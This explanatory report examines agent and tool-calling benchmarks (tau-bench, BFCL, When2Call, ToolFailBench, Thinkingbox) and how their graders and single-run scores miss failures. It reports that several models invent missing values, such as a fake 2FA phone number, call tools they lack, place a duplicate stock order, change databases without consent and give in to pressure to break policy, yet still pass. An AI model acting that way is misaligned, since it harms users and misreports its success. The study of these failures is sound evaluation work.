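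The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Both found faults in 20, and neither found any in 21. They disagreed on the other 18%, almost the same rate at which Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts disagreed with the official graders. The rates measure different things, because the audits judged whether tasks were sound, while the experts judged whether attempts succeeded. Still, the audits show that careful reviewers can disagree, so the experts' verdicts may also be wrong.

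Language models can produce a useful shortlist of possibly faulty tasks for people to check, but they weren't a good substitute for the human reviewers. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, along with 12 they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the faulty tasks and nine of the sound ones.

Reading the records also revealed differences between agents that did not show up in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressures the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

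### What the maintainers changed

*τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), now states that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. A separate HAL leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, ranks agents on the other 26. The clean scores are fairer but less precise, because with 26 tasks a score near 50% has a standard error of about ten points.

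Sierra, the company that maintains tau-bench, has corrected the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks and reports that many of the fixes came from the community. Sierra's software page, *tau2-bench*, reports more than 75 task fixes and credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. Barres, one of the benchmark's creators, gives the release date as 18 March 2026.

Sierra released its corrected tasks about four months before Vaghasiya and colleagues published their audit. They don't say which version of the tasks they used, so Sierra may already have corrected some of the faults they found. Scores from before and after the release aren't directly comparable, because the same agent may now pass tasks it failed because of errors in the old references.

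## Re-scoring the same runs by type of decision

Some turns in BFCL's multi-turn items are missing a value or a tool, and the model should ask or refuse instead of making a call. Patil and colleagues list abstention among the abilities BFCL evaluates, but state grading can pass a model that guessed when it should have asked.

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers ran 26 models on BFCL's 800 multi-turn items and scored each run twice, once with the official grader and once by the type of decision the model made.

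### A pass after an invented value

In one of their example items, the user's message leaves out a required argument. The model should ask for the value, but it makes up a placeholder, `my_token`, and calls the tool. The scripted user supplies the real value on the next turn anyway. The model then completes the task, the system ends up in the reference state, and the item passes.

The grader skips the turn with the invented value because the reference has no call there. At the next comparison, the bad call has no visible effect, presumably because it failed or a later call overwrote its result.

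In another version of the same item, a tool is missing for one turn. The model makes calls with a made-up number (`1234567890`) and a made-up card (`card123`), and passes again once the tool is back.

### Gold action recall

Zhao and colleagues sort each response into one of four types: calling a tool, asking, refusing (which includes saying that something isn't possible) or confirming. Gold action recall is the share of items in which the model takes the required type of action at some turn. For the 200 items with a missing argument, that means asking a question, and for the 200 with a missing tool, it means refusing.

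If a model had to ask in order to pass, its accuracy on missing-argument items could never be higher than its recall. When accuracy is higher, some items must have passed without a question, and the difference gives a minimum:

$$\text{share passed without asking} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy} - \text{recall}.$$

xLAM-2-8b, a model specialised for tool calls, has an overall accuracy of 71.8%. On missing-argument items, its accuracy is 65.5% and its recall is 19.5%. It therefore passed at least 92 of the 200 items (46%) without ever asking for the missing argument.

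| Model | Overall accuracy | Missing argument: asked | Missing argument: passed | Missing tool: refused | Missing tool: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b | 77.5% | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 71.8% | 19.5% | 65.5% | 10.0% | 73.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 62.5% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 47.0% | 97.5% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
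| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4% | 84.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |

The most accurate model in the study, xLAM-2-70b, almost never asked for missing arguments. GLM 5.1 and xLAM-2-8b would look nearly equal on a leaderboard because their overall accuracy differs by less than three points, but GLM 5.1 asked in 85.5% of the missing-argument items and xLAM-2-8b in 19.5%.

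Larger models weren't consistently better at asking. Accuracy on missing-argument items rose from 37.5% for the smallest xLAM-2 model to 74.5% for the largest, while recall fell from 21.5% to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training recipes explain the differences between model families, but they ran no training experiments to test this.

Qwen3-8B, by contrast, responded with a question in 84.0% of the missing-argument items but passed only 36.0%, so in at least 48% it responded with a question and still failed. Training it to ask more often wouldn't fix those failures.

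The comparison is less informative when accuracy is below recall. GPT-5.4 never asked in 56% of the missing-argument items and passed 41.5%. It may have asked in every item it passed, which would mean no hidden wrong decisions, or in none of them. Zhao and colleagues count GPT-5.4 among the models that choose the right type of action, along with Gemini 3 Pro, but its 44.0% recall for asking is about half of Gemini's. The researchers could use their records to count the items each model passed without asking, which would show how many wrong decisions were hidden.

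Calling a tool is the right decision on the 400 items where the model has everything it needs, and each model did so at some point in at least 77% of them. A model that always calls a tool would score 100% on these items, so recall for tool calls is evidence of good judgement only when considered alongside recall for asking and refusing.

### Are the labels reliable?

A program assigned the labels, recognising tool calls by their syntax and the other types by keywords anywhere in the text. Depending on the keyword list, it might mislabel a polite closing question as a request for the missing value or fail to recognise an unusually worded refusal.

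Each response gets one label, so a response that both calls a tool and asks a question counts as a call. When the researchers counted these responses as questions instead, recall for asking rose by only 1.5 to 4.5 points in the models they reported, and the models' ranking didn't change.

Counting an action at any turn is generous because a model gets credit even for asking about something unrelated. The researchers re-scored seven models, giving credit only at the turn where the value or tool was missing. Qwen3-8B's recall for asking fell from 84.0% to 66.0%, and xLAM-2-8b's fell from 19.5% to 15.5%. The gap between them shrank from 64.5 points to 50.5 but remained very large. Under the stricter count, gpt-oss-20b asked slightly more often than Qwen3-8B, although it had been eight points behind under the original count.

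The label for missing tools also doesn't separate invented calls from silent omissions, so the gaps on these items combine both. In one item, the user wants to fill a car's tank and start the engine, but the fuel tool is missing. Qwen3-8B started the engine and ignored the fuel request. The program counts this as a failure to refuse. The user would want to know that the tank wasn't filled, but the model didn't invent anything. This mix of failures may matter for gpt-oss-20b, which refused in 3.5% of the missing-tool items and passed 42.0%.

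Zhao and colleagues also audited 200 cases without human raters. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each case independently, and a third rater resolved the disagreements. The average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 out of 1 on the main labels. But two instances of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

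The audit found that the model called the missing tool in 72 of 78 missing-tool cases. The main text attributes all 78 to xLAM-2-8b, but the appendix lists only 48 missing-tool cases for xLAM and 11 for gpt-oss-20b, so the 78 probably include several models. The appendix also reports that a Qwen model asked at the right turn in 4 of 21 cases and compares this with a published recall of 19.5%, but that figure is for xLAM-2-8b. The audit supports the claim that models call tools they don't have, but it's weak evidence about how often any particular model does so.

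### Is recovery a success?

How much these hidden decisions matter depends on what the calls can do. If only the final state matters, a model that guesses, fails and then makes the right call has succeeded. A failed lookup does the user almost no harm, while asking them a question would have taken some of their time. But if a call can move money, send a message or disclose private information, reaching the correct final state doesn't undo the harm from a wrong call.

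*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a potentially harmful call. A user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but didn't provide a phone number. Qwen3-8B reasoned that it should ask for the number, then called `setup2FA` with `+1234567890`. In a real system, security codes could have gone to a stranger. Across the tests with a missing value, Qwen3-8B identified the gap in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked for the value in only 65%.

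Sometimes the damage shows up in the final state. In another BFCL item, a user wanted to buy shares while `place_order` was missing from the toolkit. xLAM-2-8b called it anyway, with the correct arguments for 150 Tesla shares at $667.92 each. When the tool became available again on the next turn, the model placed the order again, leaving the user with two orders of about $100,000 each. The simulator had evidently executed the first call even though the model had no description of the tool. A deployed system would more likely have rejected that call.

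An experiment with six models provides better evidence that unwarranted calls cause failures. Zhao and colleagues replaced any suspect call at the turn where the model should have asked or refused with a fixed sentence saying that the model couldn't proceed. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. For xLAM-2-8b, it rose from 65.5% to 72.0% on missing-argument items and from 73.5% to 82.0% on missing-tool items. So some of these calls had made models fail items they would otherwise have passed, even under a grader that looks only at the result.

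This fix is impractical because the software has to know in advance which turns don't need a call. The researchers also tried withdrawing the first suspect call, whichever turn it occurred on, and telling the model to respond without a tool. Models refused more often, but accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the five open-weight models, at most about half of these interventions occurred at the right turn, and the rest interrupted turns where the model needed to make a call.

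Other benchmarks score harmless and harmful calls differently. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, gives an invented argument a rating of 2 if it goes to a read-only tool, fails harmlessly and never misleads the user. If the tool changes something, the rating is 1, even if the call succeeds. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) is stricter and judges only the first relevant action. In one test, an agent accepted a calendar invitation that it should have marked as tentative, and later made a call to reschedule. The test still counts as a failure.

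### Confirmation and procedure on tau-bench

BFCL doesn't specify when a model should ask for confirmation, so Zhao and colleagues tested this on tau2-bench. The benchmark's policy requires consent before every change to the database, but its grader never checks for it. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the agent had obtained consent.

Qwen3-14B obtained consent for 34.2% of its 196 changes in retail tasks, yet 50.5% of the changes were in runs that passed. At least 16% of its changes were therefore made without consent in runs that passed. The closed models obtained consent for 89% to 100% of their changes. GPT-5.4, one of these models, scored 100% but was also the judge, so a second judge would have been useful.

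The results for asking differ more between BFCL and tau2-bench than Zhao and colleagues suggest. In 36 tau2-bench tasks, the customer withholds some information until the agent asks. xLAM-2-8b asked at least one question in all of these tasks, but passed only 25.0% of the airline ones and 3.6% of the retail ones. On BFCL, the same model rarely asked and usually passed, yet Zhao and colleagues treat the tau2-bench result as a repetition of the BFCL pattern. A customer-service agent has many routine questions to ask, such as the customer's name, so a question at any turn is weak evidence that the agent asked for the withheld information.

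In some tau2-bench tasks, accuracy also exceeds recall for a less worrying reason. Recall for tool calls in tau2-bench requires the agent to follow the reference sequence. xLAM-2-8b never did so in the 43 airline tasks that require calls, but it passed 16 of them. All 16 reference sequences contain only lookups, so doing them differently did not change the result. This supports the more lenient view of recovery.

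xLAM-2-8b never changed the database in these runs, which may be partly due to the setup. It passed 29.8% of the retail tasks when it also played the customer, compared with 5.3% when GPT-5.4 played that role.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for a wider range of faults in runs that the original tau-bench had passed. They had GPT-5 check whether three agents followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what they claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the passes contained at least one violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on tau2-bench.

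The first study counts an unanswered question as a violation, as well as an unauthorised refund, so these percentages aren't rates of harm. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents judged. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and found that some of the problems came from the benchmark, including contradictory scoring rules and errors by the simulated customer.

### When2Call's four choices

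A single-turn test can isolate the decision from what happens later. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives a model four possible responses to a request: answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or say that it can't help. Every request needs a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong.

They started with BFCL's live items and used a language model to create two variants of each suitable one. The first omits a required value. The second is a related request that the tools can't fulfil, such as asking for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records. The second variant is harder than most of BFCL's irrelevance items, in which the tool often has nothing to do with the request. The test set has 3,652 questions.

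For open models, the choice is the response the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows the results for the 1,062 questions with a missing value and the 1,295 that the model can't answer.

| Model | Missing value: asked | Missing value: called a tool | No suitable tool: said so | No suitable tool: called a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 95% | 4% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 39% | 6% | 35% |
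| Qwen2.5-72B | 64% | 34% | 4% | 37% |
| xLAM-7B | 60% | 31% | 13% | 24% |

Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call in 1,009 of the 1,062 cases where the correct response was a follow-up question. The other models did much better in these cases, but they hardly ever responded that they couldn't help. When no tool was suitable, Qwen2.5-72B responded with a follow-up question 46% of the time, although no answer from the user could have made one suitable.

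BFCL's irrelevance scoring would give full credit for that question, because it checks only that the model makes no call. This helps explain why the two tests can disagree. On BFCL's irrelevance items, GPT-4o scored 83.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 35.6%, but on a 300-question sample of When2Call, GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher (64.3% to 61.3%). Newer models still have difficulty with When2Call. *StateAlign* (Lu et al.) reports 66.4% for Qwen3-8B and 75.6% for Granite-4.2-8B, averaged over the three types of correct response.

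Ross and colleagues checked 50 of the unanswerable questions and found problems in nine. Four of those referred to something the user had never mentioned, so asking about it could be reasonable. They found no faults in 50 questions with a missing value, so the results for asking are more reliable. Choosing among four prepared responses also differs from writing one, although the two methods gave similar scores for models that hadn't been trained on When2Call's own data.

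### After the call: ToolFailBench

When2Call examines only the decision to call a tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) also examines whether the model uses the result. It has 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model is likely to remember, which makes answers from memory detectable. The other 250 are control tasks, which the model should answer without a tool.

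On tasks that need a tool, a model can fail by skipping the call, ignoring the result, or adding invented details to it. On control tasks, it can make an unnecessary call or give a wrong answer.

| Model | Used the tool properly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented details | Unnecessary call (controls) | Correct (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
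| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B scores within three points of Llama 3.1 70B on the tasks that need a tool, but 86 points higher on the controls. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama 3.1 70B and beats it by 89 points on the controls. Unnecessary calls seem to be a particular problem of this older Llama family, since none of the other 17 models on the leaderboard made them in more than 2% of control tasks.

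The Llama models skipped the call in more than a fifth of the tasks that needed one, so Soni's description of them as always calling tools can't be quite right. A response counts as a skip if it contains no call that the software could run, so some of these may have been attempts in the wrong format. For most models, skipping was by far the most common failure.

A program and two language models labelled each response, and the majority label was used. No person checked a sample of the labels. The benchmark also assumes that models should rely on tool results. A model that receives an implausible share price and answers from memory is counted as ignoring the result, though doing so could be useful if the tool were faulty. By the program's labels, the typical rate of ignored results was highest in finance, at about 12%, compared with less than 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models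 may have stronger expectations about share prices and company values.

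## Running the same task many times

A leaderboard that runs each task once can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that has a 50% chance of solving each task, because both score about 50%. An evaluator has to run each task several times to tell them apart. The first agent is easier to use safely because a developer can find out which tasks it solves and use it only for those.

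### pass@k and pass^k

The usual measures are pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50% on both pass@8, the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts, and pass^8, the share solved in all eight. An agent with a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt scores 99.6% on pass@8 and 0.4% on pass^8.

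The pass@k measure comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works. Tau-bench introduced pass^k for customer service, where many customers have the same problem and each expects the agent to solve it on the first try.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from c successes in n attempts. The usual method considers every possible set of k attempts out of the n, and counts the share of sets with at least one success or with nothing but successes:

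$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those attempts leaves out both failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

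The formula is correct on average, but any one estimate can be far off when k is close to n. These are the possible results for an agent with a true success rate of 80%:

| Successes in ten attempts | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The weighted average of the last column is 16.8%, as it should be, but the standard deviation is 30 points. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance:

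$$\text{Var} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\,(p^{2k-r}-p^{2k}).$$

Here w_r is the probability that two sets of k attempts, chosen at random from the n, share exactly r attempts. When k is close to n, nearly all sets overlap heavily, so averaging over them removes little noise. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the standard deviation in the example falls to about 7 points.

Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues show the same sensitivity. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of a task and a simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a refund was allowed, the estimated pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50% across personalities. Those values correspond to 14 and 15 successes out of 16, so one attempt could account for the whole difference.

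The simpler plug-in estimate is (c/n)^k. It gives 16.8% for eight successes in ten, which is correct if the true rate is 80%. But it's too high on average, because lucky runs raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. For an agent with a true rate of 80%, it would average about 29%.

### 507 business tasks, 20 attempts each

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, covers online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee and is meant to reveal some facts only if the agent asks for them. The agent must also follow a company policy, which is almost 3,700 words long for hotel bookings.

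The grader compares the final database with a single reference state, so a wrong, missing or extra change fails the task. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply. In the other 477 tasks, an agent could make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the user, and still pass.

In one task, a newly promoted employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for write access. Company policy requires the agent to handle this as a new access request. In one failed attempt, the agent instead tried to grant the access directly. It received an error that the employee already had access to the panel, and it never recovered.

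The table shows seven of the models. The last three columns give the number of tasks that each model passed in none, some or all of its 20 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
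| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 58 | 347 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 222 | 215 | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 scored almost the same on a single attempt, but when a task counted only if the model passed it on every attempt, Astra passed more than three times as many. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only about a third of its attempts, yet it passed slightly more tasks than Kimi-K3 by this measure.

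GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth of the 18 models on passing a task in a single attempt, second on passing it in all 20 attempts, and eleventh on passing it at least once. Its fifth place is uncertain because the models around it are within the margin of error, but its second place is much more certain because the third-ranked model is 16 points behind.

The published figures for passing all 20 attempts are plug-in estimates. Most are somewhat too high because a task that a model passed 19 times counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a task, instead of zero. Counting only the tasks passed every time lowers Kimi-K3's score from 17.6% to 13.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 46.9% to 45.6%. Claude Opus 5's score stays the same.

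### Tasks differ widely in reliability

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of passing each attempt on every task, and its attempts were independent, it would pass all 20 attempts at a given task with a probability of 0.665²⁰, or 0.03%. It would then probably not pass all 20 on any of the 507 tasks, but it did on 241. Its success rate must therefore be close to 100% on some tasks and close to zero on others.

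*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when the probability of success, p, varies, the average of p^k is at least as high as the kth power of the average p. Raising a leaderboard score to the kth power therefore gives a lower bound on pass^k, but for real agents this bound can be far below the actual pass^k.

A developer's options for dealing with a model's failures depend on how those failures are spread across tasks. Tasks the model never passed account for about 62% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 70% of GPT-6 Astra's, but only 14% of Kimi-K3's.

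A developer could test GPT-6 Astra, find the tasks it can't do and send those to a person. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over most of the benchmark, so avoiding them is harder.

A model may also never pass a task because the task's reference answer is faulty. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once, so such faults make at most 31 tasks impossible.

Kimi-K3 passed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but letting it retry would help only if something detected its failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts and found that in 67% the agent had changed the database, finished normally and received no error from its last tool call. In 43%, it had made a change that it shouldn't have. The benchmark restores the database before each attempt, whereas a real retry would start from the damaged records.

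Some of the inconsistency comes from outside the models. The simulated user words its replies differently each time and occasionally invents facts. Automatic judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 replies for inventing facts, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Technical errors also count as failures, so if 1% of attempts hit an unrelated error, a perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts on only 82% of tasks.

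Using average pass rate and pass@20 together can show how a model has changed. Milletarì and Kundu found that further training on similar tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average pass rate by about nine points but hardly changed its pass@20. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

### How much one run can mislead

Inconsistency on individual tasks also makes the overall score vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported software problem. They tested three models, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

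The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A two-point improvement between single runs could therefore easily be noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. This gives the following numbers, rounded up:

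| True difference | Runs if σ = 0.7 points | Runs if σ = 1.5 points | Runs if σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Smaller benchmarks are usually noisier. On LiveMCPBench, with 95 tasks, the standard deviation between reruns was 5.4 points.

Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended settings. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), but tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how the server groups requests, sometimes change which token that is. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the agent programs.

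Small differences early in an attempt can change its outcome. Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature zero, to add a feature to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then it planned to search for the class in one attempt and to check the source code in the other. In the first, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

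More runs don't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average score over M tasks, with N attempts at each, into two parts:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{MN}.$$

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. Even after 20 attempts per task, Claude Opus 5's score on Thinkingbox has a standard error of 1.9 points. Random variation between attempts alone would give a standard error of only about 0.3 points.

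Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 tasks and requires at least five attempts at each. Even so, a LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found that 24 of the 25 gaps it examined between neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were too small to distinguish from noise.

### Twelve metrics instead of one score

An agent can give the same result every time on a fixed task and still fail when the user rephrases the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a profile of twelve metrics, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

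| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether repeated runs all pass or all fail |
| | Action mix | whether runs use similar types of action |
| | Action order | whether runs take actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | whether runs need similar time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | accuracy kept when tool names or data formats change |
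| | Prompts | accuracy kept when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | whether confidence is higher for successes than failures |
| | Brier score | how close confidence is to the actual outcomes |
| Safety | Compliance | how often the agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm | how mild the violations are when they occur |

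The researchers tested 15 models on GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, working with files and reasoning over several steps, and on the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that have no known faults. They ran each task five times, reworded it five times, and tested it with altered tool interfaces and with faults injected at a rate of 20%.

**Consistency.** If an agent passes a task in a share p̂ of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

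$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2.$$

This is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs pass. Four passes out of five give 0.36. (The first version of the paper used a formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, and the researchers have since corrected it.)

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents are better at repeating the same mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than the same order (0.58 to 0.78). A different order isn't necessarily a problem, since an agent can often look up a customer and a flight in either order. Changes in order matter more to a company that has to audit how its agents reach decisions.

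Outcome consistency partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. The least accurate agent on the tracker passes 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, because it fails consistently. Under the metric's formula, an agent with that accuracy can't score below 0.44, while one with 50% accuracy could score zero.

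The robustness metrics divide accuracy after a change by accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1. When faults occurred, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Rewording the instructions caused larger losses, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The cap at 1 exaggerates losses slightly, because it removes chance improvements but keeps chance declines.

The fault results look much better than those of AgentRobustBench, where returned errors lowered scores by 29 points on average. This may be because the agents tested by Rabanser and colleagues encountered faults only some of the time, had more chances to recover, and mostly ran on stronger models.

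The researchers conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy has risen steadily. The two are still related, since the six most accurate agents on the tracker also have the six highest reliability scores. Progress was uneven. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

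### The cost of repetition, and the problem of ranking

Running Thinkingbox 20 times takes 10,140 attempts per model. Based on the published averages, Claude Opus 5 processed roughly four billion tokens across those attempts. Running BFCL 20 times would require evaluating each model on more than 100,000 items.

An evaluator who only wants to know how many tasks an agent passes 20 times in a row can stop testing a task after the first failure. For Claude Opus 5, this would have saved 19 of the 20 attempts on each of the 106 tasks it never passed. However, the evaluator could no longer calculate a simple average pass rate or pass@20 from the shortened data.

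A profile of twelve metrics takes more runs than repetition alone, because each kind of change has to be tested separately. It also doesn't produce a ranking unless someone decides how much each metric counts. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability equally, using only the Brier score for predictability. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

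Different weights would change the tracker's ranking. The agent in sixth place is second in predictability and third in robustness, but tied for eleventh in consistency. The most robust agent has the lowest outcome consistency.

The researchers suggest that organisations set minimum standards before deploying an agent, which avoids the need for weights. For example, three of the 15 agents would meet a minimum of 0.80 for outcome consistency and 0.85 for prompt robustness. The agent with the highest overall reliability score would fail because its prompt robustness is 0.84. The scores are based on only 191 tasks, so a shortfall of 0.01 could easily be chance, and an organisation would need to know the margin of error before rejecting an agent for it.

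## Whether training on clean data makes models brittle

A model that does well on clean items and badly on perturbed ones may always have had a weakness that the benchmark didn't show, or training on clean examples may have caused it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by training the same starting model in different ways and running the same perturbed tests before and after.

The two usual training methods differ in how much they expose a model to failed calls. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked examples, nearly all of them successful. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for good attempts of its own, so its training also includes what happens when a call goes wrong.

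### Twelve tools for looking up places

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (July 2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways on 6,050 examples. The examples use 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, such as one that finds a phone number from coordinates and one that calculates a ticket price. The researchers replaced place names and phone numbers with random strings so the model couldn't answer from memory, and used different places for the 880 test items.

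They then changed the test items by rewording requests or surrounding them with small talk, renaming tools, altering parameters, and making tools return errors. Changing the key that introduces a call's arguments from `args` to `arguments` made almost no difference to either model.

Tool names mattered much more. One test kept the names of three familiar tools but moved their functions, one at a time, to new tools. For example, `get_adult_cost_by_name` was now described as calculating only service fees, while a new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, returned the ticket price. Another test replaced the familiar tool's name with a random string such as `Tool_r6t7`. The table averages the results for the three tools. The last column is the rate of calls to the old tool in the first test, apparently as a percentage of all calls.

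| Training | Normal items | Old tool changed | Random name | Calls to old tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 20.8% | 22.4% | 3.7 |
| Supervised, 200 steps | 65.6% | 34.7% | 48.6% | 24.2 |
| Supervised, 400 steps | 80.8% | 47.1% | 58.2% | 18.6 |
| Supervised, 800 steps | 82.3% | 49.8% | 65.2% | 17.7 |
| Reinforcement, 40 steps | 54.0% | 48.2% | 52.8% | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement, 160 steps | 81.8% | 66.0% | 74.7% | 4.0 |
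| Reinforcement, 280 steps | 91.4% | 68.7% | 86.0% | 3.8 |

The model was about as accurate on normal items after 800 steps of supervised training as after 160 steps of reinforcement learning, so a leaderboard with only normal items would rank the two equal. When the old tool's function changed, the supervised model scored 16 points lower and called the old tool more than four times as often. This is good evidence that it relied on the literal names.

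Small changes to a tool's name could lower accuracy as much as large ones. Renaming the ticket tool `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered the supervised model's accuracy from 82.3% to 66.9%, almost the same accuracy as with a random name. Completely rewriting the name with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 78.5%. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in *RoTBench*.

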